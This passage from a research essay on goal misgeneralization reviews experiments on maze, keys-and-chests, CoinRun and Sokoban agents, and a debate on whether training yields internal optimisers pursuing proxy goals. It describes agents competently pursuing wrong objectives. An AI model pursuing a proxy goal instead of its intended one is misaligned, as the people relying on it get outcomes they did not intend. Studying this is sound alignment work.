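The control was only partial. It worked best for places near the route to the upper right corner, and less well further from it. Mini and colleagues measured it by the probability that the agent walks straight to a target $t$ steps away, adjusted for the length of the route:

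$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$, so the expression is a kind of average probability per step. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, it was 0.647 over all target squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

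### Several pulls

A commenter on the forum post asked why these channels should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese, when they might only represent the network's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that he counted a change in that belief as a change in the agent's cheese-seeking motivation. Grietzer added that different channels seemed to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

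The swaps can't settle this, because an agent would follow the implanted location on either view. Another result favours the commenter's reading. Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activity at the start of a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent moved through that maze. The agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved exactly as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the difference had no effect, which makes sense if the network already fully detected the cheese.

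Once the agent stopped responding to the cheese, it usually carried on towards the upper right, without wandering or getting stuck. Mini and colleagues also found a change to the activations that strengthened the tendency to go to the corner. When they combined this change with the subtraction, they got both effects at once. The attraction to the cheese and the attraction to the corner therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

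An independent follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), traces the conflict to a later layer, where some channels push the agent in one direction. For example, the agent goes up when one of these channels is highly active. In mazes like those from training, high activity in this channel meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the channel often became active because the way to the corner was up, and the agent still went up in about 95% of the mazes examined.

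Switching this channel off should therefore help when the cheese is at the bottom right, where going up is seldom useful. In 1,000 such mazes, the agent found the cheese 52% of the time with the channel off and 40% of the time with it on. In 3.5% of the mazes, it found the cheese only with the channel on. The test was set up to favour switching the channel off, so the change isn't a general fix. But the result does show that a push towards the corner sometimes kept the agent from reaching cheese it could otherwise have found.

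All this fits a network with several pulls whose strength depends on the situation. The network usually goes to the cheese when it is close by and near the corner, but often goes to the corner instead when the cheese is distant. Assuming a single fixed goal of reaching the cheese would lead to wrong predictions for more than a quarter of the forced choices, and assuming a fixed goal of reaching the corner would lead to wrong predictions for most of them. A single run may look like the pursuit of one square, and only a comparison across mazes reveals that the target varies. Whether these pulls should be called goals or habits is a separate question.

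In the comments on Grietzer and Turner's post, Turner rejected the idea that the conflict arose because the network was too weak. The network found the cheese in nearly every training maze, and a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer learned to do so too. Ulisse Mini had also trained new networks of the same design, which behaved in much the same way. Turner was replying to a reader who predicted that a better learning algorithm would find the cheese far more often, and that training with the cheese in 25 squares scattered across the maze would produce an agent that nearly always went to it. Turner thought the scattered cheese might well have something like that effect.

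## Keys and chests: collecting keys that are no longer needed

The corner of a maze and the right-hand end of a CoinRun level mattered in training only because the reward was there. A proxy can also be something the agent needs in order to get the reward. Koch and colleagues tested this with a game in which an agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. They trained the agent in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys.

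### Barnett's proposal

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019, a few days after Evan Hubinger suggested experiments on networks that learn to run their own optimisation process. The agent moves around a maze, picks up any key it touches and can carry any number of them. Any key opens any chest, and opening a chest uses up both the key and the chest. If the agent reaches a chest without a key, nothing happens and it can walk on.

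Barnett wanted to train the agent with plentiful chests and scarce keys. The agent would nearly always run into a chest on its way to the next key, so it would have little need to look for chests. He hoped it would learn to collect as many keys as possible. He would then make keys plentiful and chests scarce, and he predicted that the agent would spend all its time collecting keys and earn no reward. He compared this to the human appetite for calories. They were scarce for our ancestors, and many people still crave them now that food is abundant.

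To show that such an agent was competent, Barnett also suggested testing it in a maze much larger than any in training, with many keys. An agent that navigated easily and picked up many keys, but opened few or no chests, would have kept its skills without pursuing the intended goal. He also proposed comparing the trained agent with two hard-coded ones, one that collects keys optimally and one that opens chests optimally. If the trained agent behaved more like the key collector, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the proxy.

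One reader doubted that this would work if the agent could see the whole maze, because it might easily learn the rule "go to the nearest key, then to the nearest chest", which also earns a high reward when keys are plentiful. The reader suggested showing the agent only the 5-by-5 area around it and giving it a memory. The agent would then have to explore, and would do well in training by picking up every key it came across.

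### What the agent did

Koch and colleagues built their version from Heist, a game in the same family as CoinRun and Maze. In the original, the player steals a gem from behind a network of coloured locks, with keys scattered around the level, according to *Procedurally Generated Game-Like RL Environments*. They replaced this with Barnett's rules. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. They used PPO and the same kind of memoryless network as in their other experiments.

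In the test, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though there were no chests for half of the keys to open. Koch and colleagues describe its behavioural objective as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

This is milder than Barnett's prediction, because the agent did open some chests. An agent could earn the full reward in CoinRun's training levels while ignoring the coin, but collecting keys without opening chests earned nothing in this game, so the agent had to learn to open them. It had much less need to learn how far to go for one, since a chest was usually close by.

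Keys are a means to the reward, so collecting them also stays useful for a while after the shift. Suppose a test maze has eight keys and four chests. The agent needs four of the keys, and only the other four are a waste. Someone who watched the first part of the run might see nothing wrong, whereas an agent that goes right when the coin is on the left is wrong from the start.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which rebuilt the game in a simpler form, points out that a short detour for an extra key can be worthwhile. If two keys lie near the start and two chests stand together 20 steps away, fetching both keys first might delay the first chest by five steps but avoid a return trip of about 40 steps before the second. An agent is clearly misdirected when it collects more keys than there are chests left to open.

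### Why keys are easier to learn from

In the later version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect keys because they are less sparse than the reward. The agent must pick up a key before each chest it opens, so it can never have opened more chests than it has collected keys. Early in training, when it is still wandering about, it will pick up many keys that it never uses. It will touch even more chests, since there are twice as many, but touching a chest without a key has no effect.

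The game gives no reward for a key, so the value of keys has to come from the critic. Suppose that partway through training the agent reaches a particular key half the time and, once it has the key, opens a chest nine times out of ten. If a chest is worth 1 and there is no discounting, the critic's estimate of the return from that key is 0.45 before the agent picks it up and 0.9 afterwards, so picking it up has an advantage of 0.45. Opening the chest gives a reward of 1 when the critic's estimate was 0.9, so its advantage is only 0.1. At this stage, training reinforces the move onto the key more strongly than the move onto the chest, even though only the chest gives a reward.

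Nothing in training would have corrected this. The training levels had two chests for every key, so there was always a chest for each key to open. Picking up every key was a good strategy in all of these levels, and the agent never had a reason to compare the number of keys it held with the number of chests left.

The agent that Shah and colleagues trained in episodes of only 25 steps also pursued a means that was no longer useful, as it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training in 100-step episodes fixed this. An agent trained that way had sometimes encountered situations with no monsters left, where shields were useless, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

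### Chasing the icons

The game shows the keys the agent is carrying as small pictures in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these pictures and left the remaining chests unopened.

This complicates the description of the agent as a competent collector of keys. It still pursues keys, or at least things that look like them, but it already has these keys and can't reach the pictures. An agent that was good at getting as many keys as possible would ignore the pictures. "Go towards anything that looks like a key" predicts the behaviour better and fits the ordinary collecting equally well.

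The agent may rarely have seen a long row of icons in training, because with chests all around, it would usually have used each key soon after picking it up. Its lack of memory might also have kept it stuck. When the agent is pressed into the corner nearest the icons, the picture hardly changes from one step to the next, and the network has no record of having already tried and failed.

So one run can contain both kinds of failure. The agent skilfully finds its way through the maze, then pushes uselessly towards a picture. Koch and colleagues don't report how many times this happened.

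The confusion over icons doesn't explain the surplus collecting, though. In the rebuilt game, the agent receives five separate grids, which show the walls, the mouse, the chests, the keys in the maze and the keys it is carrying. Carried keys never appear on the same grid as keys on the floor, but agents still learned to put too much weight on collecting keys. The grids also show the entire maze, so the proxy doesn't need a restricted view, as one reader thought it might.

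### What the detour costs

Koch and colleagues note that collecting surplus keys would lower the agent's discounted return. The amount is easy to work out. If the agent opens its chests at steps $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_m$ and each is worth 1, the return is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,s_i-1}$$

and in these experiments $\gamma$ was 0.999. Take the maze with eight keys and four chests again. The agent has opened three chests and is carrying a key for the last one, but first spends 60 steps collecting the four spare keys. The last chest is then worth $0.999^{60}$, or about 94%, of what it would have been worth without the detour. That is a loss of 0.06 from a possible total of about 4, or roughly 1.5%.

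If the agent never reaches the last chest, because time runs out or it is chasing icons, it loses a quarter of the total. Missing that chest in only one run out of 17 would reduce the average total as much as making the 60-step detour in every run.

Adam Shimi suggested a slightly different description of the agent, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether it did open all the chests when it wasn't stuck on the icons. The answer affects whether the behaviour counts as a competent failure, since the definition requires low reward. If the agent opened all the chests, it would earn nearly the full reward and be only mildly inefficient. If it visited chests only occasionally, as Koch and colleagues' description suggests, it could lose much more reward.

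Langosco and colleagues report that the average return was much lower in the test than in training. Delay alone can hardly explain a large drop, since a chest loses half its value only after a delay of almost 700 steps. But the two returns are comparable only if the agent could have earned the same amount in both settings, and the paper gives the ratios of keys to chests but not the number of each.

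The most chests an agent can open is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. If training mazes have four keys and eight chests, and test mazes have eight keys and four chests, the maximum is four in both. If the test mazes instead have four keys and two chests, there are still two keys per chest, but the maximum is two, so even a perfect agent would earn only half of what it could in training. The drop in return is therefore weak evidence on its own that the agent lost reward it could have had. The observation that it left chests unopened while it went after icons is better evidence.

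### The rebuilt game

The rebuilt version removes this difficulty. Its training mazes mostly have three keys and ten chests, and its test mazes have ten keys and three chests, so an agent can open at most three chests in either. Walls block off some objects, but this lowers the maximum equally often in both kinds of maze. The researchers also compared the agents with benchmark agents trained only on the test kind of maze, running both on the same test mazes.

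Agents trained by ordinary PPO still did poorly in the test mazes unless about 10% of their training mazes had been key-rich. They did well in mazes with few keys, so they had learned the game. The agents that earned less in the test also carried more keys on average, which is consistent with overcollecting. An episode in this version lasts at most 128 steps, so delay can reduce a chest's value by at most about 12%. Any larger loss must come from chests the agent didn't open.

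But the average number of keys carried is a rough measure, because an agent that picks up four keys and then can't find its way to a chest also carries a lot of keys for a long time. Barnett's hard-coded key collector would help, because it would show how quickly a skilled collector gathers keys in the same maze.

Nobody seems to have published that comparison. The work on the rebuilt game comes closest, since the researchers computed the best possible return for each maze, which is what Barnett's optimal chest opener would score. Their program finds the shortest distance between every pair of objects, then tries every order in which an agent could pick up three keys and open three chests. With ten keys and three chests, there are 720 ways to choose and order the keys, 6 ways to order the chests and 5 ways to interleave the pickups and openings so that the agent always has a key when it opens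 a chest, which makes 21,600 sequences. But the researchers used the best returns to choose training mazes, and didn't build a key collector to compare with the optimal chest opener.

If someone did run the comparison, two hard-coded agents might not be enough, because the agent that Koch and colleagues describe collects every key, like the first, and opens some chests, like the second. It would be useful to add a third agent that follows Shimi's rule of collecting all the keys and then opening all the chests. This would help distinguish an agent that puts off opening chests from one that neglects them.

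The researchers tried a training method that keeps replaying and slightly altering the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. Using the exact best possible return for each maze, this method prevented the failure even when only one in 100,000 of the underlying training mazes was key-rich. But it did worse than ordinary training when the program estimated the best return from the agent's highest score so far in that maze. Chests are rare in the key-rich mazes, so the agent seldom opened all three by luck. Its highest score therefore stayed low, and the program could not detect the shortfall.

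Agents trained only on key-rich mazes had the opposite problem. They were the only ones that didn't earn a high return in mazes with few keys and many chests. A reader of Barnett's proposal had suggested that people similarly put little effort into getting things such as sunlight and company, which are now scarce, because they were once so plentiful.

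## Whether these policies are habits

An agent that keeps collecting keys when no chests are left to open closely resembles a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. If the resemblance is real, the argument for harmless failure is right that model-free training produces habits but wrong about how they fail. But the same agent found its way to keys in mazes it had never seen, which seems to be more than a habit could do.

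### New routes and surplus keys

The new routes rule out the simplest kind of habit, a fixed sequence of movements. Every test maze has different walls, so an agent that repeated a memorised series of turns would soon run into one, as Carr and Watson's rats did. But a habit can also involve different responses to different signals. Overtrained rats can choose the correct lever for each signal even after they have come to avoid the food it earns. A network that turns each picture into a move could contain a huge number of such responses, with similar pictures triggering similar moves. Its route through a new maze would then combine familiar responses in a new order.

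When keys become plentiful in the keys-and-chests game, the reward for a chest stays the same, but a spare key no longer helps to open anything. This change therefore resembles contingency degradation more than outcome devaluation.

Even that comparison is inexact, because a rat in a contingency test can learn over many presses that the food now comes anyway. The agent was no longer learning when it was tested in mazes with more keys than chests. To stop collecting keys, it would have had to recognize the surplus from the image alone and know what keys are for. Its failure to stop suggests that it didn't work this out. But an agent that planned carefully and valued keys for their own sake would also have collected them all, so this behavior doesn't show whether the agent was following a habit or a plan with the wrong goal.

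The comparison with devaluation has a deeper problem. A rat in a devaluation experiment finds out that the food has lost its value. A trained network has no equivalent experience. Its action probabilities are

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

where $o$ is the picture on the screen and $\theta$ stands for the weights, which no longer change after training. The reward appears nowhere in this expression. If the designers cut the reward for a chest from 1 to 0, the agent would go on opening chests exactly as before, because nothing that reaches the network has changed. This would be just as true of a network that worked out a complete route at every step. So every such network fails the simplest version of the test, and the failure doesn't show that its behaviour is habitual. The rats that Balleine and colleagues review were in a similar position, since they went on working for sucrose until they had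 tasted it again after their illness.

### What a proper test would need

A better test would let the network learn the new value outside the task. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment of this form with three phases: learning, relearning and a test. A version for the maze agent might start by training it in mazes that contain both cheese and grain, each with a reward. The researchers would then train it in a small separate room where cheese carries a penalty. Finally, they would stop the training, return the agent to the mazes and record which food it goes to.

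A change of behaviour in this test would be hard to interpret. In the theory Daw and colleagues proposed for rats, a habit consists of separate stored values, so an illness in the home cage doesn't change the value of a left turn in the maze. A network uses the same weights everywhere, so training it in the room to step away from cheese may weaken every move towards anything that looks like cheese, including moves in the mazes. The agent might then avoid the cheese without having worked out where any route leads.

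The researchers could prevent this by delivering the cheese in the room at random, so that no particular movement earns the penalty. But if the penalty doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the advantages of those actions average out to about zero and the actor learns little. The critic would learn a lower value for cheese, but it isn't used to choose actions after training. An agent trained with PPO would therefore probably keep going to the cheese, unless changes to the layers that the actor and critic share altered its behavior. This is some reason to expect such policies to count as habits on this test, although the prediction is based on how PPO works, not on an experiment.

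The test would also need controls. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) sets out standards for experiments that compare AI agents with people, and several apply here. A network can be copied exactly, so the researchers could compare the agent with a copy that never visited the room. They should run both many times, because the agents choose their moves partly at random. Another copy should go through the same amount of extra training without the change in the value of cheese, since further training can itself make a network forget things. The researchers should also check that the agent can still solve mazes, because an agent that had lost this skill would also reach the cheese less often.

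Schulz and Scheuber also warn that a result doesn't help to choose between two theories if both predict it. Their example is learned helplessness, in which an animal that has had shocks it could not escape later fails to escape shocks that it could. In one theory, the animal has learned that its actions make no difference. In the other, passivity is the natural response to long-lasting shocks, and animals that can stop the shocks learn to suppress it. Both theories fitted decades of behavioural experiments. To separate them, experimenters silenced a region at the front of rats' brains while the rats could stop their shocks by turning a wheel. A day later these rats were as passive as rats that had never had control, as the second theory predicts. Habit and planning may be equally hard to tell apart by watching an agent play, and intervening inside the network might be more informative.

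Nobody seems to have published a controlled devaluation test on the CoinRun, maze or keys-and-chests agents. Researchers often call a network's behaviour "habitual" because of how the network learned it. In *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), for example, the habitual movements are those a recurrent network learned over 400,000 steps of training that included reinforcement learning.

Some psychologists would object to this usage. According to *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), more recent accounts question whether habits are the same as model-free learning, and instead link a habit's strength to repetition. On such an account, PPO doesn't obviously produce habits. If an action turns out exactly as well as the critic predicted, its advantage is zero, and PPO doesn't make it more probable, however often the agent repeats it.

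### The red-seeking lander

AI safety researchers argued about a similar question before anyone ran the game experiments. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and his co-authors analysed the risk that training might produce a network that is itself an optimiser. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an explicitly represented objective. Matthew Barnett, who had proposed the keys-and-chests game a few months earlier, thought this definition left out failures that were just as worrying.

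Barnett used the game as one of his examples. He wrote that a small feedforward network could gather keys by following the wall when no key is in sight and otherwise moving towards the key, even though someone watching would assume that the agent was searching for the plan that yields the most keys. The network selects only at the last step, when it picks the action with the highest score. Nobody had yet trained a network on the game, so Barnett was describing what one might learn.

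Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, asked for a realistic example of a dangerous failure that involved no internal search. Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued the point adequately. In a later post, he described a "switch-case agent" that repeatedly checks which of several situations it is in and performs the actions listed for that situation.

To show how such an agent could go wrong, Barnett imagined training one on a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad between two flags. In every training level the pad is red. The agent might then learn three rules:

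- If there is red ground to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%.
- If there is red ground to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right one at 45%.
- If there is red ground directly below, run both at 35%.

If the agent later meets a blue pad and a red crater, it will steer competently into the crater. More knowledge wouldn't correct the mistake, because the agent is already right about where the red ground is.

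The lander acts from habit in the simplest sense, because each situation triggers a response and none of its rules refers to the purpose of landing. It still fails competently, because the rules are reapplied at every moment. If a gust pushed the craft off course, a different rule would apply and bring it back. The driver who absent-mindedly goes to the office keeps adjusting in the same way. Barnett's lander is a thought experiment, but its three rules are simple enough to show that competent failure doesn't require planning.

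Hubinger accepted that simple examples like the lander could fail in this way. He was quite uncertain, but thought an agent would need internal optimisation to have skills robust enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett had argued that a switch-case agent could become very capable if its lists of actions included complex routines, such as finding the fastest route to Paris. One reader pointed out that such a routine would itself involve a search. Barnett replied that this didn't affect his argument, because the mistake would lie in the outer rules that decide when to call the routine.

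Hubinger thought this sounded like ordinary optimisation with an objective that changes from one situation to another. Barnett compared it to a person told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. He thought it unnatural to say that such a person maximises a single objective, while Hubinger found an objective made of separate pieces quite natural. Here they seem to disagree mostly about how to describe the agent. They disagree more substantially about whether rules without any search can produce dangerous skills, and neither had evidence that could settle that question.

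Rohin Shah thought the worry didn't depend on the definition of an optimiser. He described it as the possibility that a system's capabilities carry over to new situations but its objective doesn't, where the objective is the one an observer would attribute to the system. He also thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimisers in the strict sense. He noted, however, that he had talked to Barnett just before Barnett wrote the first post, so his agreement wasn't independent support.

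The definition still matters for finding a remedy, as Shah pointed out. Researchers might find an explicit objective in a network's weights and check whether it is the right one, but they can't do this if the network contains only rules.

Another reader suggested that a system need not search all the time to be dangerous. A guard should worry almost as much about a prisoner who plans an escape for one hour a day as about one who thinks of nothing else, even though the first spends the other 23 hours reading and chatting, much like a prisoner with no plans to escape. Similarly, a policy might consist mostly of habits and still plan in a few situations, so "habit" and "planner" may be the wrong labels for a policy as a whole.

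The game experiments support Barnett and Shah on one point, because the agents failed competently whether or not they contained any search. The experiments don't show whether they did. Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address" learned optimisation, which they treat as a separate phenomenon that may or may not accompany competent failure. Alex Turner offered to bet that the maze network does not represent a reward function internally and optimise it. The channels that track the cheese are consistent with either a rule or a search, since both would need to locate the cheese.

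### A model-free agent that seems to plan

The best evidence that model-free training can produce planning, and not only habits, comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on Sokoban with a model-free actor-critic method. Their best network is recurrent, so information carries over from one step to the next. Each of its three layers has a grid of activity that matches the layout of the board, and the network runs through all three layers three times before each move. The design includes no model of the game and no search procedure.

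Guez and colleagues looked for evidence of planning in their agent's behaviour rather than inside the network. They proposed that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. Their agent did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the test levels. When they trained it on only 10,000 different levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while a smaller version of the network had a gap of 33.5 points. When they made it stand still for a few steps at the start of each level, which gave it extra computation, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

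Success on new levels is weak evidence of planning, because a large network without recurrence solved 96% of the test levels. The benefit from standing still is stronger evidence, because an agent that simply responded to the picture would gain nothing from looking at the same picture for longer. But extra time might also help an agent that settles slowly on a good response without considering its consequences.

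In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore looked inside a network of the same design. They define planning as forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences and letting them guide what the agent does, and they looked for evidence of each part.

They began by testing whether the network's activity contains information about the future. For each square of the board, they asked in which direction the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever did. They asked a similar question about the direction from which the agent itself would next arrive. Then they trained probes, simple classifiers that compute a score for each possible answer,

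$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that a layer holds for the square and $w_k$ is a list of weights for answer $k$. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction. These probes did far better than probes that received only the board itself, so the network must have done much of the work of predicting the moves.

The predictions, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Several paths grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network first forms a short route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predicted paths came steadily closer to what the agent later did.

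A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans inside the network. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, and added the probes' weights to the network's activity to make it represent the longer route. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the agent then took the longer route, and the percentage when they added random numbers of a similar size instead.

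| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random numbers | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The agent normally takes the shorter route, so these changes made it choose a worse solution. This is strong evidence that the represented routes guide its moves. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples where a path changes for what looks like a good reason.

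### Does the network search?

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes having a plan from searching for one. It defines search as producing several plans, predicting how each would turn out and selecting the best. The researchers found clear evidence of a plan. A probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. On difficult levels, changing the network's activity sent a box in a new direction chosen by the researchers in about 49% of cases. This rose to about 82% when they tried all the other directions and counted a case as a success if any of them worked without leaving the box obviously stuck.

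Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find evidence that the network compares plans. No probe recovered a value for each plan, and the levels that needed more thinking time weren't those in which a standard search program had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network gradually improves a single plan rather than choosing among several. If that is right, the network plans in an everyday sense but might not be an optimiser by Hubinger's definition.

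The researchers also explained an odd habit of the agent's, in the ordinary sense of the word. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step carries a small penalty. The circles apparently give the network time to finish its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo. The plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about three quarters of the early circles disappeared when the researchers gave the agent six steps to plan before moving. When they trained agents that were penalized less for standing still than for moving, those agents replaced many of the circling steps with standing still.

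In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later study of how the network builds its plans, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that individual channels store the moves directly. High activity at a square in a "push right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what 59 such channels had stored from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing 37 of those 59 at random still lowered the success rate by 41.3%.

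The connections between these channels extend a path one square at a time. Pushing a box right moves it one square, and the connections for "push right" shift activity one square to the right. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps so that another path can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the connections as part of a learned model of how moves change the board. Nobody had built such a model into the network, and its training did not require it to predict the next position. They found similar connections in four other networks that they had trained separately.

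So a model-free method can produce a network that stores a plan, improves it and acts on it. This refutes the claim that model-free training *always* produces a policy without planning. But the Sokoban policy would still fail a devaluation test. The network's weights are fixed after training, and it receives no information about what a solved puzzle is worth. If the designers stopped rewarding solved puzzles, it would go on planning how to solve them. By the devaluation test alone, the policy would count as a habit, even though it plans its moves dozens of steps ahead.

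### From Sokoban to the three games

The Sokoban network is recurrent, so it can start a plan on one step and finish it on a later one. The networks in the three game experiments have no memory. Guez and colleagues note that a deep feedforward network could in principle carry out repeated calculations within a single step, but it can't save partial results for the next one.

Planning may not require recurrence, though. Bush and colleagues also examined a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers, trained on Sokoban in the same way. The probes for box moves became more accurate up to about the tenth block, as though the network were improving its plan from one block to the next. It had a workable plan by the tenth block in two of four example levels. Changing the represented plan also changed what the agent did. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but Taufeeque and colleagues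 (2024) also report that a feedforward network represents a plan that affects its moves. The CoinRun and maze agents' lack of memory is therefore not enough to show that they don't plan.

Sokoban rewards planning more than the cheese maze or CoinRun does. A bad push can lose the agent the whole reward for finishing a level, and the agent may not see the consequences until many moves later. In the cheese maze, a wrong turn only delays the agent while it walks back. CoinRun has fatal mistakes, but an agent can avoid a saw or a pit by responding to what is directly ahead. Training on the maze or CoinRun might still produce planning, but a network could do well in either game with much less of it.

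The maze agents are the harder case. Their mazes have no loops, so a feedforward network could find the route by treating every dead end as wall, which creates new dead ends, and repeating this until only the path between the mouse and its destination remains. Each layer could do part of this. The agent would then have a correct route through a maze it had never seen, without comparing possible plans. It is unknown whether the maze network does this. Mini and colleagues found where the network represents the cheese, but that does not show whether it computes a route. Using the methods of Bush and colleagues, a probe could test whether the network's activity at the start of a maze predicts the turns at the far end.

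### What broadly capable agents must learn

The Sokoban studies concern particular networks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that the behaviour of any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals contains enough information to reconstruct how its world works, regardless of how the agent was trained.

The theorem applies to an agent that receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent must have at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance of achieving every goal up to depth $n$. Its world must have a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and fixed rules, and the agent must be able to observe it fully. If $P$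 is the true probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate that one can extract from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.37 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 5, and by at most about 0.11 for one that can handle depth 51.

In the proof, the agent must choose between two goals that can't both be achieved. Suppose a door sometimes sticks, and the agent has to choose between opening it more than six times in ten tries and opening it six times or fewer. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying the threshold of six and noting where the agent's choice switches, an observer can estimate how often the door opens.

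The condition on depth is essential, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even when nothing about these probabilities can be learned from its behavior. The requirement that an agent meet the standard for every goal may matter less in practice. In a small artificial world with 20 situations and 5 actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

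The theorem doesn't cover the agents in the three game experiments. Nobody can give the CoinRun agent a different goal, such as going left, because it takes no goal as input and was trained on a single reward. It also can't see most of the level, which is off the screen.

Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. The theorem depends only on which action the agent takes for each goal and history. An enormous table listing the right action for every combination of the two would satisfy its conditions, and the same procedure would recover the probabilities from the table. Such a table contains a model of the world only in the sense that someone could work the model out from it. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that "model-free" describes what a broadly capable agent has learned, but it leaves open whether the agent looks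 up its actions or plans them.

### The dilemma

The argument for harmless failure doesn't hold, whether or not the policies in the three games are habits. If they are, habits can fail competently. If they aren't, model-free training doesn't guarantee habits, and evidence about how habits fail may not apply to the policies it produces.

Changing the meaning of "habit" doesn't make it true both that the agents' policies are habits and that habits fail harmlessly. If the word means only a fixed sequence of movements, the rats in the shortened maze are good evidence that habits break down when conditions change. But the agents that found new routes weren't repeating fixed sequences, so their policies weren't habits. If the word covers any set of responses that situations trigger, the agents' policies probably are habits, but so are the lander's three rules, which would carry it smoothly into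 the crater. With a meaning between these, such as insensitivity to devaluation, it is harder to tell which claim is false.

The weaker claim that model-free training usually produces habits, and that those habits usually fail incoherently, could still be true. A few competent failures can't refute a claim about what usually happens, especially since Langosco and colleagues chose changes that would separate the proxy from the reward, rather than a representative sample of the changes an agent might meet.

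## What decides which way a policy fails

CoinRun agents ran skilfully past a coin that had been moved, but an agent's skill broke down when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the image. A model-free policy can therefore fail while still acting skilfully, or it can fail incoherently. Whether such policies usually fail incoherently depends on how they were trained and what changes afterwards.

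Langosco and colleagues propose two conditions for competent failure. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after a change, and a proxy has to correlate with the reward during training but diverge from it later. An agent trained without enough variety tends to memorise actions that stop working when the level changes. If there is no such proxy, a skilled agent keeps earning its reward.

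Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies. But an agent trained under both conditions could still learn the intended goal. They expect it to learn the proxy when the proxy is easier to learn, either because the network learns its features more easily or because it appears more often than the reward, as keys did.

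### How many levels a skill needs

In one experiment on the family of games that includes CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Each attempt began at the first level and ended at any failure. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games but rarely got past the twentieth. Tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

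The first CoinRun paper shows how much variety it takes to avoid this. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels of the same kind, with the coin still at the end. They did the same with a maze game in which the agent has a memory and sees only the area around it. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed.

| Game | Training levels | Success on those levels | Success on new levels |
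|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| CoinRun | 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| CoinRun | 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| CoinRun | 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Mazes | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| Mazes | 8,000 | 98.5 | 83.3 |
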